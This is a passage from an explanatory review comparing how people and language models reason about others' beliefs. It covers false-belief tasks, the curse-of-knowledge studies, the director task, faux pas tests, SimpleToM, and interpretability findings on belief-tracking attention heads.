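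Language models' mistakes about beliefs therefore don't all go in one direction. Models tend most strongly to attribute false beliefs when a story resembles the standard test and when they reason at length, perhaps because reasoning gives them more chance to identify the story as a false-belief task and answer accordingly. This also happens in stories without transparent containers. Shapira and colleagues gave ChatGPT a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B, with both of them in the room throughout. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move. Few adults would make that mistake, and it is stable enough in some models to count as alien in the sense defined earlier. It is harder to say whether the mistakes with transparent containers are alien too, since people also fail some of those stories, and settling the question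 would take an item-by-item comparison.

### The computation inside the models

Researchers can also study what a model computes while it reads such a story, if they have access to its internal values. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can find out what some of the internal values do by replacing them with values from another story and seeing how the model's answer changes.

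Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with two Llama models and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. In their stories, two people each fill a container with something. Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a given container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that person did not see it filled. The models proceed roughly as follows:

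1. They tag each person, container and drink according to whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, they store the tags of the person and the container that go with it. These work like an address.
3. When the question arrives, they copy the tags of the person and container in question to the end of the text. These work like a pointer, which the model matches to the address to find out whether it needs the first drink or the second.
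4. They use that result to fetch the word for the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. In one particularly convincing test, they took two stories, one that the model would answer with "coffee" and one with "tea", and moved the pointer for the drink from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. There the pointer led to the other drink, and the model answered "beer", which it would not have said for either story on its own. This result fits the idea that the model looks up the answer by position, and would be hard to explain if the model were reciting a remembered ending.

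Another lookback tracks who can see whom. When the story includes a sentence like "Bob can observe Carla's actions," the model gives that sentence its own tag and later uses the tag to add what Carla did to what Bob knows.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines whether any of these mechanisms are specific to beliefs by comparing three kinds of problem that share a structure but have very different content. In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. In the third version, a line of Python code makes a separate copy of a list before the original changes. Each problem has a matching version in which the belief,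 photograph or variable is up to date, for instance because Alice watches the truck leave.

The researchers examined all 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the analysis in Gemma 2 27B. One group of heads, in the middle to upper layers, detects whether a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieves the answer. The heads that detect the mismatch are largely the same for beliefs, photographs and code. When the researchers added the internal signal for an outdated photograph to a story about Alice, it shifted the answer toward the other location 111% as much as the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code shifted it 75% as much.

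This bears on whether models that give human answers also compute them the way people do. Brain imaging has linked a region at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes to reasoning about other minds. It responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as a sign that people have dedicated machinery for such reasoning. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in Qwen, though they stress that a circuit specific to beliefs could exist alongside the shared one. They used only three story templates and two fairly small models. They also cite Melanie Sclar and others (2025), who used a program to search for stories that models fail. Characters come and go in more varied ways in these stories, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell as low as 9%. It is unknown whether models use the same heads for stories like those.

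The mismatch signal suggests an explanation for the errors with transparent containers. The usual sequence, in which a character leaves, an object moves and the character returns, may switch the signal on, and the word "glass" may not switch it off. When Sahin and colleagues added the signal to stories in which the character has a true belief, the heads that retrieve the answer shifted their attention from the current location to the old one, which is the error GPT-4 made with the glass chest. The lookback study also fits this explanation. Its models used a sentence about who could observe whom to update a character's knowledge, and the stories with transparent containers have no such sentence.

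But this remains a guess. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, with containers that the text describes as opaque. Sahin and colleagues' stories have no transparent containers either, and neither study looked inside GPT-4 or Claude. We also don't know why the signal would come on too readily. The best explanation so far is Shapira and colleagues' idea that written stories contain few characters who see what is there and believe it. A direct test would be fairly easy to run on any open model that makes the error. Researchers could measure the mismatch signal while the model reads about Anna and her transparent container, then add that she recognizes what is inside and measure it again. The explanation is probably right if the signal drops as the answer becomes correct, but if the answer changes and the signal doesn't, the error has another cause.

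## Two biases adults show when judging what others believe

Adults rarely fail the Sally-Anne test, so psychologists measure the curse of knowledge in them by asking for a probability instead of a choice. People also credit someone with a false belief more readily when asked what she "thinks" than when asked where she will go. Researchers have now tested language models for both biases.

### Vicki and the four containers

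Birch and Bloom described the first bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007). They gave adults a picture story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to one of three other containers and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants stated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

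Vicki believes in every version that her violin is in the blue container. Birch and Bloom varied only what they told participants about where Denise had moved it. They told one group it was the red container, another group the purple one, and a third group only "another container".

People who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34%, compared with 23% among people who didn't know where it was. They gave the blue container 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts a prediction mainly when the object's actual location is a plausible place to search. Vicki might well try the red container because it stands where she left her violin, but she has no reason to try the purple one.

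The experiment had only about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated it seven times with 3,074 people in total. Here are the average chances that participants gave the red container in the original and in the largest of the seven replications, which was also the only one to vary the order of the containers:

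| What participants knew | Birch and Bloom | Largest replication |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in the red container | 34% | 22% |
| The violin is in the purple container | 19% | 16% |
| The violin is in "another container" | 23% | 17% |

The effect was smaller but still there. Psychologists often express the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Birch and Bloom's effect had a d of 0.47, not far below the 0.55 to 0.59 for comparable effects in three- and four-year-olds. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's combined estimate was 0.20, or about five percentage points compared with Birch and Bloom's eleven. A study the size of the original would have had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubted that the effect matters much in everyday life.

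Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also questioned whether the task measures what it is supposed to. In one experiment, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one a 31% chance, while people who didn't know where the violin was gave it 22%. A third group, who read a version in which Denise only rearranged the containers, gave it 29%. Nobody in the first and third groups had been told that the violin was in the red container, so that knowledge can't have raised their figures. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two conflicting versions of events in mind may itself cause some interference.

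Later evidence puts the effect somewhere in between. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, ran three similar experiments with 1,308 people and estimated a d of 0.31, or 0.39 when they calculated it the way the earlier studies had. They suspected that the replications had found a weak effect because many participants saw Vicki as belonging to a different ethnic group. But across their own experiments, the bias did not depend reliably on whether the character was from the participants' own group, from another group or a dog. (In two of the experiments the dog was outside and had to scratch at a window, so that nobody would assume it could smell the ball.)

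The curse of knowledge is therefore probably real but modest in adults, at least on this task. It accounts for less than half the gap between people's answers and the supposedly correct 100% for the blue container. Even when Birch and Bloom's participants didn't know where the violin was, they gave the blue container only 71%, and most of the rest went to the red container. Giving the red container some probability isn't clearly a mistake, because a real Vicki might walk to the spot where she left her violin before noticing that the containers had moved. None of these studies observed what people in her position do.

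### GPT-5 without the bias

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The paper appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. The 1,350 trials used different names, objects and colours. The story was in text, but a version with pictures gave similar results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini.

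GPT-5 put about 100% on the blue container in every condition and at every level of effort. Its answer did not change when it knew where the violin was, so it showed no curse of knowledge on this task.

GPT-4o-mini put only 12% to 35% on the blue container and spread the rest over the others. It seemed to be estimating where the violin could be, with little regard for what the character believed. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the story didn't reveal the violin's location, but about 77% when it did. Knowing the location improved its predictions, which is the opposite of the human bias.

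Yongsatianchot explains this by looking at individual responses. When GPT-4o wasn't told where the violin was, 70% of its responses contained the same error as GPT-4o-mini's. When it was told, it mostly gave 100% either to the blue container or to the container now in the blue one's old place, as if the character would remember the position rather than the colour.

That second error is more human than it looks, since human participants also gave the red container around 20% when they had no reason to think the violin was in it. But people's averages reflect some uncertainty about what Vicki will do, while GPT-4o was certain of one answer on one trial and of another on the next. GPT-4o's improvement with extra knowledge has no such human counterpart and is closer to an alien error.

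GPT-5's answers would be correct if the question were where the character believes her violin is. But GPT-5 was asked for the chances that she would look in each container first, and an answer of 100% ignores the possibility that she forgets or looks elsewhere out of habit. GPT-5 may have treated the story as a test with one right answer, which is how most texts present false-belief tasks.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how average human participants would answer. GPT-4o-mini again answered according to where the object was, and GPT-4o's predictions for the blue container were too low. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85%, while people in Birch and Bloom's study gave 59% to 71%.

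Those human figures come from the small original sample, but GPT-5's prediction also looks too high compared with the replications. In Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's seven experiments, the average for the red container ranged from 16% to 33%. That leaves at most 67% to 84% for the blue one, and less if participants gave anything to the other two containers.

GPT-5's written reasoning offers some clues about where its predictions came from. Between 46% and 62% of the traces included research findings, such as that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those findings mostly come from tasks with two containers, and the share of people who choose a container differs from the average chance that people assign to it. The correct mechanism, that participants' own knowledge might affect their answers, appeared in 15% to 21% of the traces. The idea that the character might confuse a container's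 position with its identity appeared in 30% to 36%.

GPT-5's prediction lies between its own answer of 100% and what people said. This fits Epley and others' explanation of egocentric errors in people, which is that they start from their own view and don't adjust far enough. But the traces suggest at least as strongly that the model relied on a partly relevant statistic it remembered. A written chain of thought doesn't prove what caused an answer, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

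### Estimating what students find hard

Exam questions are a harder test of whether models can predict human mistakes, because there is no story that contains the answer. Test developers need to know how hard a new question is, and they normally find out by trying it on hundreds of students. A model that could predict the result would save them much of that work.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models' difficulty ratings for more than 4,000 questions with difficulty measured on real students. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the questions in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

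| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average of 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| SAT maths | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| All four | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

GPT-4.1 did best overall, although GPT-5 is better at solving the questions. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of any model on the medical exam, but on SAT maths it did worse than several much weaker models, including GPT-3.5 (0.40).

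The models, particularly the stronger ones, also agreed with each other more than with the student data, so asking several models gives less independent evidence than it seems to. When Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of the best models, adding weaker ones eventually made the result worse. On SAT maths, the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best single model to a peak of 0.66 with 14 models.

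Li and colleagues tried the natural remedy of telling the models to answer the questions as a student of low, average or high ability, but this typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 97.8% of the SAT reading and writing questions right as a weak student and 97.6% as itself.

Role-play was also unreliable when the models rated difficulty. The same student role could improve a model's ratings on one exam and worsen them on another. Averaging the ratings across roles helped, raising GPT-5 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling out rather than to the models imitating students successfully. They deliberately didn't describe what a weak student is like and gave no examples of real mistakes, so a prompt with such examples might work better.

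They then checked whether the models at least found the same questions hard as students did. For this they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, and treated the 21 language models as a class of examinees:

$$P(\text{examinee } m \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the examinee's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Fitting the formula to the models' right and wrong answers gives each question's difficulty without relying on the models' comments about it.

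This measure's correlation with difficulty for students was only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths. On the medical exam, at least 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A model's own performance on such questions would be little help in predicting which ones people find hard, because the model would get hardly any of them wrong.

### Whether "curse of knowledge" is the right name

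Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge. If they are right, GPT-5 lacks the bias when it reads about Alice and her violin but has it when it thinks about students. Both can be true because the story contains everything needed to work out Alice's belief, so a model can follow what she saw and ignore a single fact, where the violin is now. An exam question doesn't include which wrong answer tempts a 17-year-old or which step she tends to forget. Someone who knows the subject can't work this out just by setting that knowledge aside and has to draw on experience with learners.

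For the same reason, the name may not fit Li and colleagues' main result, which doesn't measure a distortion that comes from the model's own knowledge. A rank correlation isn't affected by errors that apply equally to all questions. If a model rated every question as much easier than it was but ranked them correctly, its correlation would be 1. GPT-5's correlation of 0.34 therefore shows that it is poor at judging which questions are harder than others. Eyal and colleagues insisted on the same distinction between bias and inaccuracy for people.

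Li and colleagues found evidence of a bias in the models' ratings, which clustered towards the easy end and so overestimated the students. A curse of knowledge would produce an error in this direction, and Yongsatianchot points out that human experts routinely overestimate what novices know. GPT-5 similarly overestimated how well people would do on the violin task.

However, showing that knowledge causes the overestimate requires varying the knowledge, as Birch and Bloom did. Li and colleagues showed the models the correct answer every time they asked for a difficulty rating. Seeing the answer may have made the questions look easier, but there were no ratings made without it for comparison. A simple test would be to hide the answer for half of the ratings.

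They did test a related idea, that models rate a question as easy when they can solve it themselves. They took pairs of questions, one that a model had answered wrongly and one correctly, and calculated how often the model rated the wrongly answered one as harder. Chance would give 50%. Most models were close to 55%, and GPT-5 averaged 67%. Apart from GPT-5 and a few others, the models' ratings had little to do with their own success, which counts against the simplest version of the curse of knowledge. The result doesn't rule out an effect of seeing the answer, since the models saw it for both kinds of question.

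Li and colleagues apply the name most directly to the failed role-play, where they write that models "cannot unsee the correct answers they already possess". This difficulty in setting knowledge aside affects how well the model plays a role, not its estimate of anyone's beliefs. A person who can't convincingly imitate a bad chess player may still know exactly which mistakes bad players make.

In the difficulty ratings, models seem to know too little about students' mistakes and tend to overrate students, but nobody has established why. Li and colleagues didn't have teachers rate the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models' errors are humanlike.

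A newer study, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), does vary the knowledge. It had models speak as characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't understand the language hears them, and a companion then asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Lucky guesses would be equally common in both, so if a model names the mirror or the warehouse more often in the scene that mentions them than in the twin, it must be using something the character can't know.

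Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, relied on speech in a language the character didn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech the character couldn't hear, the figure was 72 points. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the game listed only the languages the character knew, but 3 when it reasoned at high effort.

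The name suits this error better, because here the model's knowledge demonstrably changes what it writes for a less informed character. The error still doesn't look much like the human bias. Adults in the violin task moved their estimates by five or ten points, while the open models gave the secret away in most replies. The error can also depend on formatting. With one version of the prompt, Gemma-4-31B never revealed speech that the character couldn't hear, but it did so in 62 places when Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing the scene.

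Zhang suspects that the models are continuing a story from the author's point of view. Fiction often tells the reader what foreigners are saying or what a character has failed to notice. Consistent with this, models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to take the role of the scene's author and write the character's line. Zhang did not test people on the task, so we don't know how well they would do.

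### What "thinks" implies

The curse of knowledge pulls a prediction towards where the object really is. The wording of a question can push it the other way. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared people with 41 open-weight models on stories like this one. David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In one version David is out when she does this, and in another he watches her. The story then ends with one of two unfinished sentences:

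- David thinks the wine is in the
- David goes to get the wine from the

The answer should depend only on whether David saw the move. There were 12 such stories, each in 16 versions that also varied the order in which the two places were mentioned. The human data came from an earlier study in which 613 people each completed one story. For the models, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two possible next words, here "garage" and "fridge".

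People completed 82.7% of the stories correctly. The models averaged 56.4%, and the best, versions of Olmo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 74.5%. Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on what David had seen. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Seven additional models, most with around 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what David had seen, but the best of them scored only 73.4%.

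Both people and models were more likely to answer "garage" after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get". This bias helps when David didn't see the wine being moved out of the garage, because "garage" is then the right answer, but it causes mistakes when he did. Trott and colleagues think the verb explains the bias. "David knows the wine is in the garage" commits the speaker to the wine being there, but "David thinks" does not. A speaker who believed David was right would usually say "knows", so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong.

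This wording effect was about as large in people as in the median model (49th percentile), but what David had seen affected people's answers more than it affected those of any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's probabilities. For every model, adding whether David had seen the move improved the prediction, so the model's probabilities didn't fully account for how this affected people's answers.

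Trott and colleagues suggest that the two effects differ because they require a learner to do different things. If people often write "she thinks" before something doubtful or false, a model can learn the association from the words alone. To use what David saw, it has to track who was in the room and when, and combine this with where the wine was. They leave open whether people do this better because of their experience of the physical world, their dealings with other people or something innate.

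The wording result is weaker evidence about people than it may appear. It shows that learning from text could be enough to produce a bias the size of the human one, but not that people acquire it that way. The models varied enormously, and some showed the opposite effect, so it would not have meant much if the human bias had only fallen somewhere within their range. It is more informative that the human bias fell in the middle.

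What David saw affected people's answers more than the 41 models' answers, but this is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the 41 models were released between 2023 and 2025 and answered in a single step without reasoning. GPT-5's near-perfect answers about the violin suggest that it would be more sensitive to what David saw than people are. Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "thinks" still influences models that strong. This is worth checking because some reasoning models tend to attribute false beliefs too readily in altered stories.

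A comparison between people and models is also fair only if the question uses the same verb for both. Birch and Bloom asked where Vicki would look for the violin. If they had asked where she "thinks" it is, the verb's hint of a false belief might have offset some of the curse of knowledge.

### When the ability and the bias appear in training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same stories to investigate whether models learn to respond to "thinks" before they learn to track what people see. Testing only a finished model can't answer this, so they used Olmo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers have published copies saved at many points during training.

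Only the two larger Olmo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rose above chance, and they did so late in the first and longest stage of training. Pythia with 12 billion parameters stayed at chance, probably because it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 5 trillion for the largest Olmo 2. The smallest Olmo 2 also stayed at chance, although it was trained on 4 trillion. To rise above chance, a model apparently needs to be large and to train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

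Here is how often the largest Olmo 2 was right, averaged over all the saved copies:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

Two wrong answers in the bottom row mean "garage", so we can calculate each factor's effect. Changing the verb from "goes to get" to "thinks" raised the share of "garage" answers by 38 percentage points when David had missed the move and by 28 when he had watched it. Whether he had missed the move changed the share by only 18 points with "thinks" and 8 with "goes to get". For most of its training, this model responded more to the verb than to what David knew.

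The ability and the bias overlapped as they developed. Towards the end of the first stage, the model suddenly improved on stories in which David misses the move and "goes to get" the wine. At the same time, it got worse on stories in which he watches the move and "thinks". Both changes are shifts towards answering "garage", so part of the model's apparent new understanding of false beliefs may be a greater general tendency to attribute them.

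Later training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, helped with the stories in which David misses the move and "goes to get" the wine, but it did not change the effect of "thinks". Rivière and colleagues note that Tom Kouwenhoven and others found similarly mixed effects of later training on Olmo 2 in a study published around the same time.

Rivière and colleagues also asked factual questions about each story. The largest Olmo 2 model learned to report where the wine was at the beginning and at the end earlier than it learned to judge beliefs, and its answers about location were more accurate. One would expect this order if judging beliefs builds on following events.

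The model got other questions wrong. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, but the model favoured "garage" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The tendency was stronger in stories where David had missed the move, as if the model had attributed his false belief to her too. Rivière and colleagues didn't put these questions to people, but few adults would make that mistake. The model also tended to name Marta rather than David when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, often even when it could say what David wrongly believed.

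## Inferring a belief but failing to use it

Knowing what someone believes is of little use if that knowledge isn't used to predict what she will do. Adults often know what another person can see but still act as if she could see everything. Language models make an error that looks similar, though the cause may be different.

### The director task

The classic evidence about people comes from *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003). A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of everyday objects, and the director told the participant which ones to move. The participant had already hidden one object in a bag, so the director couldn't know what it was. In one case the hidden object was a roll of tape, and a cassette tape was visible to both. When the director asked for "the tape" to be moved, she could only mean the cassette.

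Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases. Over four chances, 71% of them did so at least once and 46% at least twice. Nobody did when the bag held something that didn't fit the instruction. In a second experiment, participants still made the error even though they believed the director was mistaken about what was in the bag. Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults can tell their own beliefs from other people's when they reflect on it, but don't routinely use this ability to interpret what others say.

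Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, argue that the errors partly reflect good theory of mind. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her will normally choose her words carefully, so it is reasonable for a listener to pick whatever fits them best. The experimenters' script broke that expectation, because "tape" describes a roll of tape at least as well as a cassette. Hawkins and Goodman ran the task online with pairs of participants, first with the scripted instructions and then with directors who used their own words:

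| | Original study | Online, scripted | Online, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to move the hidden object at least once | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Share of all cases | 30% | 43% | 24% |

Directors who used their own words were more precise. Many of the remaining errors involved two pairs of similar objects, hairbrushes and erasers, and without those pairs the error rate fell to 10%. Scripted instructions therefore make listeners look more egocentric than they are. But a listener who checked what the director could see would never choose the hidden object, however badly the director described the intended one. People do still skip this check, though on Hawkins and Goodman's account they have a good reason to.

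The psychologist Ian Apperly divides such judgments into three stages: working out what the other person knows, keeping it in mind and using it. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the errors to the last stage. The researchers told 68 students that the director couldn't see certain slots and so "cannot possibly ask you to move" anything in them. Half the students were also told to consider her perspective when she asked for, say, the short torch. They chose the wrong object 56% of the time. The researchers talked the other half through the example, explaining that the shortest torch might tempt them but the director couldn't see it, so she must mean the middle one. These students chose the wrong object 5% of the time.

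A second experiment, with 100 people, tested the parts of this example separately:

| What the example explained | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Only that they should consider her perspective | 38% |
| Why the shortest torch is wrong | 21% |
| Why she must mean the middle torch | 13% |
| Both | 9% |

Explaining which torch the director must mean had a statistically reliable effect, but warning people against the tempting one did not. The worked example did more than clarify the task, because students in the first experiment who hadn't heard it still chose wrongly about half the time after their first correct choice.

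Other evidence also suggests that working out the director's view is easier than using it. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) found in *Error rate on the director's task* that people made no more errors when they had to judge how an object looked to another person than when they only had to judge whether that person could see it. In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, Apperly, Carroll and colleagues found that people did much better when told to ignore every slot with a grey background than when told to consider the director's perspective. Using someone else's perspective also seems to take effort, since people do it less well if they have less working memory or have to attend to a second task.

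### Faux pas and the reluctance to commit

A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. To recognise one, the listener must work out what the speaker doesn't know and then commit to that interpretation.

Strachan and colleagues included faux pas in a set of five tests that they gave in 2023 to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model took every test 15 times. Of the study's 1,907 human participants, 250 took these five tests, about 50 for each. The others took part in follow-up experiments. Here is how the models compared with people:

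| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories, such as ones involving deception | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The last row reverses the usual order of the models. In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

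GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer Lisa's ignorance, might consider it but be unable to rank it above the alternatives, or might judge it most likely but not commit to it.

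To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly, and GPT-3.5 improved a lot. This supports the third explanation, at least for GPT-4.

However, "didn't know" was the right answer in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues therefore tested the models and 900 people on six new stories, each with three versions. The speaker's remark suggested that she didn't know the relevant fact in one version, suggested that she did in another, and suggested neither in the third. GPT-4 changed its answers much as people did. LLaMA2 answered "didn't know" more often for the version that implied ignorance than for the neutral one, but it didn't distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge. Much of its excellent score on the original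 test apparently came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

LLaMA2 also found offence everywhere. This is how often people and models answered that somebody had said something they shouldn't have:

| Version of the story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Speaker seems to know | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

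GPT-4 remained more cautious than people even when asked only what was more likely. It gave no firm answer for 47% of the neutral stories, compared with 9% for people. When the story implied that the speaker knew, the figures were 19% for GPT-4 and zero for people.

Whether this caution is an error depends on the purpose of the question. The story never states what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is literally correct. People pick an answer anyway because they usually need to decide how to treat someone in Lisa's position, and the scoring counts their answer as correct. In the director task, people seem to make the opposite mistake and settle on an interpretation too quickly.

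Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it from making things up. Testing a model before and after such training would show whether they are right. If they are, the caution reflects how OpenAI trained its models in 2023 more than it reflects language models in general, and later training could easily have changed it.

### Mouldy crisps and a snake in a toolbox

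The clearest evidence that models fail to use what they can infer comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model answers three questions about the story, each with two possible answers:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
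- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore probably pay for the can, and it is reasonable for her to do so. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could signal to a model that someone's knowledge matters. They cover ten kinds of situation, including hidden flaws in second-hand goods and secrets on locked phones.

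Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest of them GPT-5 from August 2025. Here are some of the scores, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
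| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know, but predicted her behaviour correctly only 64% of the time. Most models scored well below chance on the last question because they tended to condemn people for not acting on facts those people couldn't have known. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an AI assistant has read that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned hormone. It assumes that an athlete who eats there also knows this and will refuse the burger, so it doesn't warn him.

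One of GPT-4o's answers shows what goes wrong. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to choose whether the neighbour would offer to help carry it or keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned as follows:

1. There is a venomous snake in the toolbox.
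2. The neighbour sees Emily carrying the toolbox.
3. Because the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, the neighbour will be concerned about safety.
4. The neighbour will therefore keep away and alert animal control.

The third step treats the neighbour as knowing about the snake. GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would act this way "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, without explaining how the neighbour could know. Thinking step by step didn't lead it to check what the neighbour knew.

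Gu and colleagues then tried different kinds of help. These are the results for two of the models:

| Help given | GPT-4o: behaviour | GPT-4o: reasonable? | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Advice to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% | 68.9% | 27.1% |
| Advice to think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
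| Reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Advice to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| The reminder and the more specific advice together | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Telling the models to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Telling them to think step by step helped both, but they still scored much lower on predicting behaviour than on awareness, and below chance on judging what was reasonable. Reminding them what the characters knew corrected most of the errors, although GPT-4o still scored below chance on what was reasonable with the reminder alone. The models could evidently connect ignorance with behaviour once the prompt pointed it out. But a user who already knows that the neighbour's ignorance is the key to the problem has little need for the model's prediction.

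The results probably overstate how well the models understand what characters know. The right answer to the awareness question is always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% without understanding anything. The scores of the smallest models suggest that some models do lean toward "no". Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got 91.8% of these questions right, while the version with 3 billion got only 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at understanding people.

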